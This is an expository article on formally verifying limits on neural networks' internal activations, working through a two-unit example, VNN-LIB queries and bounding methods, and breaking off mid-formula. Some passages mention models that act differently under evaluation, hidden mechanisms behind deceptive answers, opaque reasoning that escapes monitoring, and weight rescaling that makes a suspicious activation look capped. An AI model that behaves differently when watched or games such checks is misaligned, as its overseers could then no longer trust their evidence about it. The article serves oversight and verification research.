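# Formally specifying and verifying limits on the internal operations of machine learning systems

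## What it means to prove something about the inside of a neural network

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish what a system can and cannot do. Engineers have long applied it to computer chips and some critical software. Since about 2010, researchers have also applied it to neural networks, the learned systems behind much of modern artificial intelligence. Most of this work concerns a network's outputs, such as whether a collision-avoidance system always advises an aircraft to turn right when another approaches from the left. A smaller and newer body of work concerns what happens between input and output. Here researchers try to prove that some quantity inside the network stays below a limit, or that one part of the network accounts for a certain behaviour.

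The inside of a network needs this kind of attention because nobody writes it. A training procedure adjusts many numbers, billions in a large language model, until the outputs fit the training examples well. Anyone who has the file can read every number but will learn almost nothing from them about what the network will do on a new input.

### The parts of a network

A network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results along with a constant (the bias), and applies a simple function to the total. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay the same for every input. A unit's output is called its activation, and it changes with the input. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers.

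One very common choice for the simple function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It passes positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, a paper that comes up often in this field, describe each layer of such a network with a single rule:

new activations = ReLU(weights × previous activations + biases)

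Applying the rule layer by layer gives the output. Every activation is a function of the input, built only from multiplication, addition and ReLUs, which is why one can prove theorems about it.

A network small enough to work through by hand will serve for the examples. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each of which may lie anywhere between −1 and 1. It has one hidden layer with two units:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

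h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

Its output is y = h1 − h2. All the weights are 1 or −1 and all the biases are zero.

When x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, the two sums are 1 and −1, so h1 = 1, h2 = 0, and the output is 1. When x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.5, the sums are 1.5 and 0.5. Both are positive, so they pass through unchanged and the output is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. A person who sees only the outputs cannot tell these two cases apart, although h2 is zero in the first and both hidden units are active in the second.

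Language models are transformers, networks that take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and use a further component, attention, to move information between positions in the sequence. For a given position, an attention head computes a share for each token up to that point, with the shares adding up to 1, and passes on a mixture of the information those tokens carry, in proportion to their shares. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained tiny transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. They found that the attention share rises by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up in the size of the number, and that the head then copies whatever it attends to, which is mostly the largest number. Attention shares are activations, so the weights and the input together determine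 their values, as with any other activation.

### Testing and proof

Testing means running a system on some inputs and looking at the results, whereas a proof covers every input in a stated set, called the domain. For the small network, the domain is the square of all pairs (x1, x2) with both coordinates between −1 and 1, which contains infinitely many points.

The claim that the output never exceeds 1.99 is false, because at x1 = 1 and x2 = 1 the hidden units are 2 and 0, and the output is 2. But the counterexamples fill only about one part in 107,000 of the square, all in one corner. A tester who tried 100,000 inputs at random would have roughly a 39 percent chance of missing them all.

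The claim that the output never exceeds 2, however, has a short proof. Each input is at most 1, so x1 + x2 is at most 2, and so is h1. A ReLU never produces a negative number, so h2 is at least 0. Subtracting a nonnegative number from a number that is at most 2 leaves at most 2. This proof covers every input without running the network.

In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Edsger Dijkstra (1970) considered testing a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers by trying every pair. There are 2^54 pairs, and at some tens of microseconds each, the test would take more than 10,000 years. Dijkstra concluded that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show ...".

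Testing can prove a claim about a network if the domain is finite and small enough to check every input. Gross and colleagues could run their transformers on all of the roughly 16.8 million sequences of four numbers between 0 and 63, and such a run is a proof, though a long one. They chose sequences of four because those were the longest they could feasibly check exhaustively. Testing every input is impossible when the inputs are continuous. Earlier certification work on the aircraft collision-avoidance system that Katz and colleagues studied had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters. The networks proposed for that system take distances, angles and speeds as inputs, so there are infinitely many possible encounters between any two simulated ones. Katz and colleagues point out that no number of simulations could establish that the networks contain no faults.

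### Specifications and verifiers

Proving something about a system requires a specification, which is a precise mathematical statement of what the system must or must not do. In the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021), a specification has a precondition, which defines the relevant inputs, and a postcondition, which must hold for those inputs. For example, a specification for the small network could be that if x1 and x2 both lie between −1 and 1, then y lies between −2 and 2.

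When Alan Turing proved a program for computing factorials correct in 1949, he could compare it with a mathematical definition of the factorial. Nobody has a mathematical definition of a picture of a cat, or of a correct translation from English to Hindi, which is the main reason people train networks for such tasks. So, as Albarghouthi explains, people who verify networks prove selected properties instead of full correctness. In practice these are mostly limits, such as that the answer does not change when the picture gets slightly brighter, or that the robot does not move right when there is an obstacle on its right.

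A verifier is a program that tries either to prove that a network meets a specification or to find a counterexample, which is an input in the domain that violates the specification. For the small network, it should prove that "y never exceeds 2". The point (1, 1) is a counterexample to "y never exceeds 1.99". A single counterexample is enough to disprove a specification. Dijkstra's *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition* (1970) criticizes programmers for protesting that a failure was only a very special case, when a mathematician would give up a conjecture after one counterexample.

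How far to trust a verifier depends on whether it is sound and whether it is complete. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes this as the most important way to classify verifiers where safety is at stake. A sound verifier never reports a false statement as proved. One that claimed to have proved that the small network's output never exceeds 1.99 would be unsound, because the output can go higher. A complete verifier answers every question, given enough time. Suppose the question is whether h1 + h2 ever exceeds 3. The sum never exceeds 2, so the answer is no. But a crude verifier might work out that each hidden unit can reach 2, add the two figures to get 4, and stop without an answer. It is therefore incomplete, though it may well be sound, since it has reported nothing false.

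*Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (2019) describes an incomplete method as one that may fail to prove a true statement, though any proof it finds holds. If it finds none, the user has no answer but can try a better method. An unsound verifier gives the user proofs that may be wrong.

### Limits on outputs and limits on the inside

The properties in Albarghouthi's textbook concern a network's inputs and outputs, "but not the internals". An internal limit is a specification about activations or mechanisms inside the network. For the small network, such a limit might require that h1 + h2 never exceed 1.5.

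That demand fails, and checking the output would not reveal this. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, both hidden units equal 1, so h1 + h2 is 2, but the output is 0, the middle of its permitted range from −2 to 2. The output specification holds at every point of the square even though the internal one does not, because the final subtraction cancels most of what the two hidden units contribute.

Verification can also use facts about a network's internals as steps towards proving a claim about its output, whereas for an internal limit those facts are the claim to be proved. The proof that y never exceeds 2 used h1 and h2 as such steps, and any proof shorter than trying every input has to do something similar. Dijkstra had already argued, using the multiplier, that we can only sample a mechanism's behaviour as long as we treat it as a black box, so we have to take its structure into account.

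People usually want such a claim because they worry that a mechanism could stay inactive through all the tests and act only on some rare input afterwards. Current language models make this a practical concern. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release for an international expert assessment of AI, reports that some models can distinguish evaluation from real use and alter their behaviour accordingly. Good test results from such a model are mainly evidence of how it behaves under test. An outside auditor who can only send in questions and read the answers has little other evidence. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that access to weights and activations permits far more scrutiny.

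Internal limits are unnecessary when somebody can write the bad output down as a formula, as engineers can for an aircraft advisory. A proof about outputs then covers every input in the domain, including the rare ones, so it would rule out any hidden mechanism that produces the bad output. For a language model, nobody has a formula for a deceptive or dangerous answer. It is easier to write a statement that a particular activation stays below 0.1, and if that activation drives the deceptive answers, proving the statement would rule out a mechanism that no test had triggered. The proof isn't worth much until somebody establishes what the activation does and whether the network has another route to the same behaviour.

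### From programs to circuits

Proofs about programs are nearly as old as programs. Turing's proof of 1949, as Albarghouthi recounts it, established a small fact about each instruction and then combined these facts into a theorem about the whole program. Verifiers still work in much the same way. The method spread furthest in chip design, where mistakes are hard to patch after sale. Harrison, in *Floating-point verification*, puts the cost to Intel of a faulty division instruction in its early Pentium processors, in 1994, at about $475 million. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification* (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, 2009) describes how Intel later verified the part of the Core i7 processor that carries out its more than 2,700 basic operations. A single operation can have 2^160 possible combinations of inputs. The work took about twenty person-years, and the team dropped its usual method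 of testing, which aims random inputs at a list of interesting cases. Three bugs still reached the manufactured chip, one of them because the specification was incomplete, but every other major part of the processor had more.

The first attempts to verify neural networks, in 2010 and 2012, handled at most 20 hidden units. In 2017 Katz and colleagues proved properties of 45 prototype networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with 300 ReLUs. For one property they found a counterexample, an input on which the network departed from the table of advisories it was meant to replace. All of this work concerned claims about outputs, and claims about mechanisms have been verified only recently. Interpretability researchers look for circuits, which are parts of a network that they think are responsible for a particular behaviour. They check a circuit by patching, which means replacing the activations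 outside it with chosen values and seeing whether the circuit alone still gives the network's answer, usually on a sample of inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a verifier to prove that circuit and network agree, to within a set tolerance, over a whole continuous region of inputs. In the small network, for example, if h1 alone is the circuit and h2 is patched to zero, the output is exactly right wherever x2 is at least as large as x1 and wrong everywhere else in the square. A sample that happened to fall entirely in the first half would not reveal the error.

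## Writing down a limit on internal operations

The small network breaks the demand that h1 + h2 never exceed 1.5, but the sum does stay below 2.5 on the whole square. Both demands put a range on activations, which is the simplest kind of internal limit. The general form is

for every input x in D: a ≤ h(x) ≤ b

where D is the domain, a and b are fixed numbers, and h(x) is one activation or a weighted sum of several. Other internal limits restrict how fast an activation may change, what must follow from it, what it may depend on, or how long a computation may run where nobody can read it.

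A network's size makes such limits hard to prove, but not hard to write. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, shows that a single formula can define every activation in a ReLU network, and that its length grows only in proportion to the network. Each unit adds one short clause. If z is the total that reaches a ReLU and h is its activation, the clause is

(h = z and z ≥ 0) or (h = 0 and z ≤ 0)

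A limit on a hidden unit takes no more writing than a limit on the output, because the output is the last of the activations the formula defines.

### Sensitivity, rules and independence

A cap on sensitivity limits how much a quantity may change when the input changes a little. The smallest cap that holds is the Lipschitz constant. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, write the condition for a network's outputs, and it has the same form for a hidden layer:

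for every x and x′ in D: ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ K · ‖x − x′‖

The bars stand for the largest change in any single coordinate, and K is the cap. In the small network, moving each input by 0.1 can change h1 by at most 0.2, so h1 satisfies the condition with K = 2. A low cap helps limit mechanisms that act only on rare inputs. If h1 were zero everywhere outside a patch of inputs 0.01 across, K = 2 would keep it from rising above 0.01 inside the patch.

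A rule says that a condition on the activations guarantees something about the output. Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025), in *Prophecy*, write it as

for every x in D: if σ(h(x)), then P(y(x))

Here σ is a condition on the units of one layer and P is the property the output should have. The condition can list which units are active (above zero) and which are inactive, or it can set thresholds. For example, the small network satisfies the rule "if h1 > 1, then y > 0" for every input in the square. If h1 exceeds 1, so does x1 + x2, and since x1 is at most 1, x2 must be positive. The output is then 2·x2 if h2 is active and h1 if it isn't, and both are positive. The proof needs the input bounds because the final subtraction alone would give a negative output for h1 = 1.1 and h2 = 2, a pair that no input in the square produces. The Prophecy tool finds candidate rules from patterns in recorded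 activations.

A claim of independence says that one part of a system has no influence on another. Wurm takes the formula from computer security, where its name is non-interference. Some inputs are public and the rest are secret, and the requirement is

for every x and x′ in D: if x and x′ have the same public part, then N(x) = N(x′)

where N is the network's output. Replacing N by a hidden activation gives an internal version, which is a stronger demand. Suppose x1 is secret and the domain shrinks to x1 between 0.5 and 1 and x2 between −0.5 and 0.5. Both hidden units are active there, so the output is (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2·x2, which does not depend on x1 at all. The hidden units do depend on it, and anyone who can read them can recover x1 as half of h1 + h2.

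Wurm considers exact independence the wrong requirement for a trained model. If the secret correlates with anything in the training data, the network will fail the test, typically by a margin too small to matter. A usable version would replace N(x) = N(x′) with a tolerance, such as |N(x) − N(x′)| ≤ 0.01. The formula can also be too weak for its purpose. Boetius and Leue give a fairness condition requiring that the decision stay the same when only a sensitive attribute changes. They add that a developer can satisfy it trivially by withholding the attribute from the network, which is not enough to make decisions fair in practice.

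### Computation that nobody can read

Many language models write out their reasoning as text before they answer, and a person or another program can monitor that text. The computation between one token and the next happens in activations, which are much harder to read. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a measure of how long that unread computation can get. Break a function f into elementary steps, such as adding two numbers, multiplying two numbers or applying a ReLU. Some steps have to wait for others, and the longest chain of waiting steps is the depth of that breakdown. Then

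depth(f) = the smallest depth of any breakdown of f of reasonable size

opaque serial depth = the largest depth(f_u) over all readable points u

where f_u is the function that computes u from the readable points before it. The limit is that opaque serial depth stays at or below some number D. "Reasonable size" means polynomial in the number of parameters, which excludes the trick of storing every answer in one enormous table.

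In the small network, each hidden unit takes a multiplication, an addition and a ReLU, and the output takes another multiplication and addition, so the depth is at most 5. It could be lower, because multiplying by 1 is unnecessary. For Gemma 3 27B, an open language model from Google, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate an upper bound of 11,662 for the longest text the model accepts. Calculating this kind of bound doesn't require a search over inputs, because it depends only on the architecture.

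The figures depend heavily on definitions. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) counts any function of two 32-bit numbers as a single step, so the whole small network, which turns two numbers into one, has depth 1. The figures depend even more on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma is a language model that drafts a block of text and then revises it in repeated passes. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its depth at 1.1 times that of a comparable Gemma 4 model if people can read the information it carries from one pass to the next. If they can't, the depth is roughly 48 times as large at the maximum number of passes, though the model usually makes 12 to 16.

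Sheffield and colleagues try to settle this by asking where the tokens come from. Text counts as readable if the model first learned to produce it from material people understand, if the model has gained no new kinds of output since, and if nobody has modified it to treat the tokens as some other kind of data. The text still counts as readable if ordinary training later garbles it. They accept this so that a developer can work out the figure before training begins, but a model could then meet the cap while writing text that nobody can follow.

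### VNN-LIB

VNN-LIB is the common language for writing these statements in a form a verifier can read, and the annual competition for neural network verifiers uses it. A VNN-LIB file, called a query, contains the question about a network. The network itself is in a separate file in ONNX, a standard format for trained networks.

*Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) describes the first version of VNN-LIB. The paper's general definition of a property covers the result of every operation in the network, but the language only had variables for inputs and outputs. The paper's example is a cruise control with three inputs: the car's speed, the relative speed of the car ahead and the distance between them. The formula requires the recommended acceleration to lie between −3 and 1, but the sentence explaining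 it says between −1 and 3, and a verifier would check whichever range was in the file.

Version 1.0 also had no formal grammar, so different verifiers implemented incompatible variants. It could not specify whether numbers were exact real numbers or the rounded floating-point numbers that computers use. It also did not define the mathematical meaning of a query, so it was impossible to prove that a verifier answered the right question. *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced a replacement in December 2025, and *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) presented its theoretical foundations the following May. Version 2.0 adds a command, declare-hidden, that names the values at a chosen point inside the network. A query can also refer to several networks, and it must specify its number types.

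Leaving out the opening line with the version number, the limit h1 + h2 ≤ 2.5 looks like this:

```
(declare-network small
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-hidden H real [2] "hidden")
  (declare-output Y real [1]))

(assert (and (>= X[0] -1.0) (<= X[0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] -1.0) (<= X[1] 1.0)))
(assert (> (+ H[0] H[1]) 2.5))
```

Indices start from zero, so X[0] is x1 and H[0] is h1. The quoted string "hidden" is the name of the hidden layer's output in the ONNX file. Operators come before the numbers they apply to, so the last line means h1 + h2 > 2.5.

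That is the opposite of the limit, because a query describes a violation. The verifier searches for an input that makes all the assertions true at once, in this case a point in the square where h1 + h2 exceeds 2.5. If such a point exists, the query is satisfiable and the point is a counterexample. Otherwise, the query is unsatisfiable, which proves the limit that h1 + h2 is at most 2.5 everywhere in the square. Hadad and colleagues also write a formula for the unsafe outputs instead of the safe ones.

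The correct answer to this query is "unsatisfiable". When both hidden units are active, their sum is 2·x1, which is at most 2. When only one is active, the sum is that unit's activation, which is also at most 2. If the threshold were 1.5 instead of 2.5, the query would be satisfiable, and the verifier could return x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.

It is easy to write the limit itself in the last line instead of its negation. The result would then be "satisfiable", which shows only that some input obeys the limit. A mistake in the domain is worse because it can make any limit appear proven. For example, if the file required x1 to be both above 1 and below −1, no input would qualify, so every query would be unsatisfiable.

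The type "real" in the query lets the verifier treat the network as a function on exact real numbers. The deployed network will round, so a property proved this way may not hold for it. Roy and colleagues included the option because many existing verifiers work that way, and they wanted query writers to accept the risk explicitly. They also checked the standard's definitions for consistency in Agda, a program for writing machine-checked proofs. But ONNX has no formal semantics yet, so a query's meaning is incomplete until someone precisely defines the operations in the network file.

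Version 2.0 of the standard can express internal limits, but developers can adopt it without supporting hidden layers in their verifiers. The standard provides a way for a program to report which features it lacks.

### Near one input, everywhere, and across two runs

Whether a limit holds depends on the domain as well as the formula. A local specification covers a small region around one known input, and a global one covers every input the system might receive. If each coordinate can vary by up to 0.1 from the point x1 = 0.5, x2 = 0, then h1 + h2 is at most 1.2. The limit of 1.5 therefore holds locally there, even though it fails globally.

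Boetius and Leue observe that nearly all verification work has been local, so it gives no guarantee for inputs unlike the known ones. Local proofs can cover the whole domain when there are two input variables, since 100 regions of that size fill the square. A small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, would need 5^784 regions, a number with 548 digits.

A global specification can also take a different form from a local one. Local robustness means that a classifier gives the same answer for every input close to a chosen picture. The right answer for that picture is known, so one run on a nearby input is enough to reveal a violation. Without a fixed picture, the specification has to compare any two inputs that lie close together, so a counterexample is a pair of inputs. Boetius and Leue point out that the obvious global version is too strict. If every pair of neighbours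 must get the same answer, the network must give one answer to everything, because any input can be reached from any other in small steps. They suggest either allowing small changes in the scores or adding an answer that means "not robust here".

Claims that compare runs are called hyperproperties. The sensitivity cap and the independence claim above are hyperproperties, and so is monotonicity, which requires that an output never fall when a certain input rises. Wurm notes that regulators impose monotonicity in credit scoring and insurance pricing, where a risk score must not drop when a risk factor goes up.

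A verifier can check such a claim by running two copies of the network side by side and tying their inputs together. Under version 1.0, users had to merge the copies into a single ONNX file first. The verifier then could not reuse what it had worked out about one copy for the other, and the file it checked was not the file anyone deployed. In version 2.0, a second declaration can simply state that it refers to the same network. The following query concerns the claim that raising x2 never lowers the small network's output:

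```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input A real [2])
  (declare-output B real [1]))
(declare-network g (equal-to f)
  (declare-input C real [2])
  (declare-output D real [1]))

(assert (== A[0] C[0]))
(assert (<= A[1] C[1]))
(assert (> B[0] D[0]))
```

The assertions describe two inputs with the same x1, where the second has the larger x2 but the smaller output. No such pair exists, so the query is unsatisfiable. The query sets no bounds on the inputs, so the claim holds for all real inputs, not only those in the square. A similar keyword, isomorphic-to, is used for two networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a model before and after retraining.

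### The same function at a different scale

Double both weights into h1 and halve the weight out of it. The small network becomes

h1 = ReLU(2·x1 + 2·x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

y = 0.5·h1 − h2

Doubling the total that reaches a ReLU doubles its activation, and the halved weight cancels this, so the output is the same as before at every input. But at x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, h1 is now 4 and h2 is 0, so h1 + h2 is 4, which exceeds the limit of 2.5.

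The same rescaling works for any ReLU unit and any positive factor λ, with the incoming weights and bias multiplied by λ and the outgoing weights divided by λ. *Path-SGD* (2015) described this freedom as a problem for training. Rescaling can also make a network meet a limit it used to break, which is more troubling for anyone who relies on the limit. The original network breaks the limit of 1.5, but halving the weights into both hidden units and doubling the weights out of them brings the largest sum down to 1. A developer who had to show that a suspicious ReLU activation never exceeds 0.1 could do so by choosing a small enough λ, without changing the network's outputs.

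The original proof is still correct for the one file of weights it covers, where h1 + h2 is at most 2.5. But the example shows that this bound has meaning only together with the weights that carry the activation onwards, so it is not by itself a fact about the network's behaviour. Anyone who changes those weights needs a new proof.

Rescaling doesn't affect some internal limits. Multiplying by a positive number never turns a unit on or off, so a rule that mentions only on and off units still holds. Exact independence is also unaffected, because h1 depends on x2 if and only if 2·h1 does. Opaque serial depth doesn't change either, because it is defined for the function and not for a particular set of weights. Limits on attention shares still work because the shares always add up to 1. But rescaling can break a rule that sets a threshold on a unit's value. The rule that y > 0 whenever h1 > 1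 was true of the original network, but in the rescaled one x1 = 1 and x2 = −0.4 give h1 = 1.2 and y = −0.8. The sensitivity cap on h1 also has to double, from 2 to 4, while the cap on the output stays the same.

One remedy for the others is to fix the scale before stating the limit. *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (2023) gives a procedure that turns any ReLU network into a normalised one that computes the same function. In the small network, dividing each activation by the sum of the absolute values of its incoming weights would be enough. The limit is then h1/2 + h2/2 ≤ 1.25 for the original weights and h1/4 + h2/2 ≤ 1.25 for the rescaled ones, and both hold.

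Another option is to limit each unit's contribution to the output instead of its activation. The contributions have sizes h1 and h2 in the original network and 0.5·h1 and h2 in the rescaled one, so their sum never exceeds 2 in either. In a deeper network, later units can be rescaled too, so one has to multiply the weights along each whole path from input to output, which cancels every λ. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) defines the path-lifting as the list of these products. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) uses it to bound the difference between two networks' outputs. A bound based on the ordinary distance between their weights can become arbitrarily loose, because rescaling one network can increase that distance without limit while leaving its outputs unchanged.

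Contributions seem the better quantity to limit when the worry is that a mechanism might influence the answer, because a large activation with a tiny outgoing weight has little effect. They are less reliable in deep networks, where contributions along different paths can cancel and the sum of their sizes may greatly overstate the effect. A cap on each unit separately is also easy to evade. If two identical units replace h1, each with half the outgoing weight, each contributes half as much as h1 did and the output stays the same. A cap on the total contribution of a group of units prevents this, provided the group includes every copy. However, the cap limits only how strongly the group affects the output and doesn't establish whether the group has anything to do with deception or planning.

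## How a bound is computed and proved

A few lines of algebra showed that h1 + h2 stays below 2.5 on the square. A verifier has to find such an argument mechanically, often for networks with thousands of units. The exact set of values a layer can take is usually too complicated to compute, so most methods work with a relaxation, a simpler set or function that contains every behaviour of the original. If nothing in the relaxation breaks the limit, no real activation does. If something does, the verifier can't conclude anything yet, because the violation may lie in a part of the relaxation that no input produces.

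### Intervals

Interval propagation keeps only a lowest and a highest value for each quantity. Let z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2 be the totals that enter the two hidden units. Both inputs range from −1 to 1, so each total ranges from −2 to 2, and each ReLU turns that into a range from 0 to 2. Adding the two upper ends gives

h1 + h2 ≤ 2 + 2 = 4

The same method works for any layer. It finds the highest value of a weighted sum by taking the upper end of each input's range where the weight is positive and the lower end where the weight is negative. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice. The method can also check limits on hidden units without modification, because it computes a range for every unit on the way to the output.

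The bound of 4 is correct but twice the true maximum. h1 reaches 2 only when x2 = 1, and h2 only when x2 = −1, but the two intervals don't capture the fact that both units depend on the same x2. The bounds get looser in deeper networks because each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide.

Cutting the domain into strips tightens the interval bounds. If x2 lies in a strip from c to c + w, then h1 is at most 1 + c + w and h2 is at most 1 − c, so their sum is at most 2 + w. Four strips of width 0.5 cover the square and give a bound of exactly 2.5, so intervals alone prove the limit. A limit of 2.1 would take 20 strips. A limit of 2 also holds, but no number of strips would prove it, because every strip has positive width. As with local proofs, cutting up the domain is practical only for networks with few inputs.

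### Zonotopes

A zonotope is a set that keeps track of shared dependence. It consists of all the points one can reach from a centre by adding fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own factor β between −1 and 1. In the small network x1 = β1 and x2 = β2, so

z1 = β1 + β2

z2 = β1 − β2

So far nothing is lost. A ReLU is not linear, so the method replaces it with a straight line and an error term. For z between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) always lies between z/2 and z/2 + 1. Two new factors, β3 and β4, cover the errors:

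h1 = z1/2 + 1/2 + β3/2

h2 = z2/2 + 1/2 + β4/2

Adding the two lines makes β2 cancel, which is what the intervals could not do:

h1 + h2 = 1 + β1 + β3/2 + β4/2 ≤ 3

This is better than 4 but still above 2.5. Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025), in *Out of the Shadows*, get more out of the same formula by running it backwards. A violation would need the right-hand side to exceed 2.5. The two error terms add up to at most 1, so β1 would have to exceed 0.5, and β1 is x1. Every input with x1 up to 0.5 is therefore safe, and the verifier can repeat the calculation on the rest of the square. There, each z lies between −0.5 and 2, and over that shorter range ReLU(z) is at most 0.8·z + 0.4. Since z1 + z2 = 2·x1,

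h1 + h2 ≤ 1.6·x1 + 0.8 ≤ 2.4

No violation is possible there either, which proves the limit. Koller and colleagues present the method for unsafe outputs, but it works equally well for a hidden layer, because the inputs, the hidden values and the outputs are all formulas in the same factors.

### Linear bounds with adjustable slopes

The most successful verifiers use a method known as CROWN, which places each ReLU between two straight lines. If z ranges from l, below zero, to u, above zero, then

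α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α between 0 and 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. For the range from −2 to 2 it is z/2 + 1, so

h1 + h2 ≤ (z1/2 + 1) + (z2/2 + 1) = x1 + 2 ≤ 3

At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, both units have an activation of 1, but the line allows 1.5 for each, which accounts for the whole gap between 3 and the true maximum of 2.

In a deeper network, the calculation starts from the quantity to bound and works back towards the input. It replaces each activation with its upper line if the activation's coefficient is positive and with its lower line if the coefficient is negative. It then writes each z in terms of the previous layer, and repeats both steps until only inputs remain. For an internal limit, the calculation starts at the hidden layer instead of the output. Verifiers already do this, because they need l and u for every unit before they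 can compute its lines.

The slope α matters whenever a formula subtracts an activation, as the small network's output does:

y = h1 − h2 ≤ (z1/2 + 1) − α·z2 = (0.5 − α)·x1 + (0.5 + α)·x2 + 1

The right-hand side can reach 3 with α = 1, but it never exceeds the true maximum of 2 with any α from 0 to 0.5. Every slope gives a valid bound, so a program can search for the best slope without risking a false proof. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), the program α,β-CROWN does this by gradient ascent, repeatedly moving the slopes a little in the direction that improves the bound.

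The β in the tool's name stands for a set of multipliers that bring in conditions on hidden units. (They have nothing to do with the factors in a zonotope.) Take the earlier rule that y > 0 whenever h1 > 1, in the case where h2 is active and y = 2·x2. Over the whole square, 2·x2 could be as low as −2. But h1 > 1 means that x1 + x2 − 1 is positive. Subtracting twice this positive amount from 2·x2 leaves

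2·x2 − 2·(x1 + x2 − 1) = 2 − 2·x1 ≥ 0

so y itself must be above zero. The multiplier here is 2. As with the slopes, any multiplier that isn't negative gives a valid bound, and the program searches for a good one.

α,β-CROWN can also add cuts, which are inequalities that hold for the real network but not for its relaxation. In the small network, h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 1 holds at every point of the square, and it gives the exact maximum of 2 immediately. The difficulty is finding such an inequality and showing that it holds.

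### Splitting into cases

A ReLU needs a relaxation only while the sign of z is open, because its graph is a straight line on either side of zero. Splitting the problem by sign therefore makes the network exactly linear in each case:

| Totals entering the units | h1 + h2 | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≥ 0 | 2·x1 | 2 |
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 | 2 |
| z1 ≤ 0, z2 ≥ 0 | x1 − x2 | 2 |
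| z1 ≤ 0, z2 ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every input in the square belongs to at least one of these cases. The maximum is 2, and the limit of 2.5 is proved.

With 300 units there would be 2^300 cases, so verifiers try to avoid checking most of them. Branch and bound keeps a list of open subproblems, starting with only the original question. The verifier takes a subproblem from the list and computes a bound for it. If the bound is within the limit, that subproblem is finished. Otherwise, the verifier tests a real input, usually the one where the relaxation gave the worst value. If that input breaks the limit, the search ends with a counterexample. If it doesn't, the verifier splits the subproblem in two and adds both halves to the list. If the list becomes empty, the limit holds.

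On the small network, the opening bound of 3 settles nothing. The zonotope formula suggests trying x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, where the real sum is only 2. So the verifier splits on the sign of z1. When z1 ≤ 0, h1 is zero and h2 is at most 2, and that half is finished without looking at the sign of z2. When z1 ≥ 0, the bound becomes

h1 + h2 ≤ z1 + (z2/2 + 1) = 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1

which still reaches 3 at the corner where both inputs are 1. Splitting this half on z2 gives 2 on both sides. The proof needed three final cases instead of four. In a large network, one early bound can remove an enormous number of cases, so a great deal depends on which unit the verifier splits first. NeuralSAT, another leading tool, also records combinations of signs that it has ruled out, so that it doesn't explore them again elsewhere.

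Intervals, zonotopes and linear bounds are sound but, on their own, incomplete. The bound of 3, for example, is correct but too loose to prove a limit that does hold. Adding splits on the signs makes a method complete for ReLU networks if it fully uses the sign conditions in each final case, because there are finitely many cases and the network is linear in each. Completeness does not guarantee that the search will finish quickly. The problem is NP-complete, and Koller and colleagues note that the number of subproblems can grow exponentially. Smooth functions, such as the exponential in attention, are not made of finitely many straight pieces, so splitting their range makes the relaxation tighter but may never make it exact.

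### Solvers

Another approach is to give the whole query to a general-purpose solver. The solver receives one variable for each input, each z and each activation, along with the equations that connect them and the inequality h1 + h2 > 2.5. It then looks for values that satisfy all of these constraints at once. Internal limits, and internal conditions that the query assumes, such as h1 > 1, only add linear inequalities over variables the solver already has.

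Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built for the aircraft networks, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. It begins by ignoring the ReLUs. It might start from x1 = x2 = 0 with h1 = h2 = 1.3, which satisfies all the linear conditions although both activations should be zero. Reluplex then repairs one unit at a time. Moving the inputs to x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.3 makes z1 equal to 1.3, which matches h1, but makes z2 equal to 0.7, which does not match h2. Correcting h2 to 0.7 lowers the sum to 2, which no longer exceeds 2.5. If repairs to the same unit keep failing, the solver splits on that unit's sign. Its successor, Marabou, has replaced this repair procedure with one that adds up how badly the current values violate the ReLU conditions and tries to reduce the total to zero.

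Mixed-integer programming turns the choice of sign into a variable d, which must be 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it isn't. For a unit whose z lies between l and u, the conditions are

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·d, h ≤ z − l·(1 − d)

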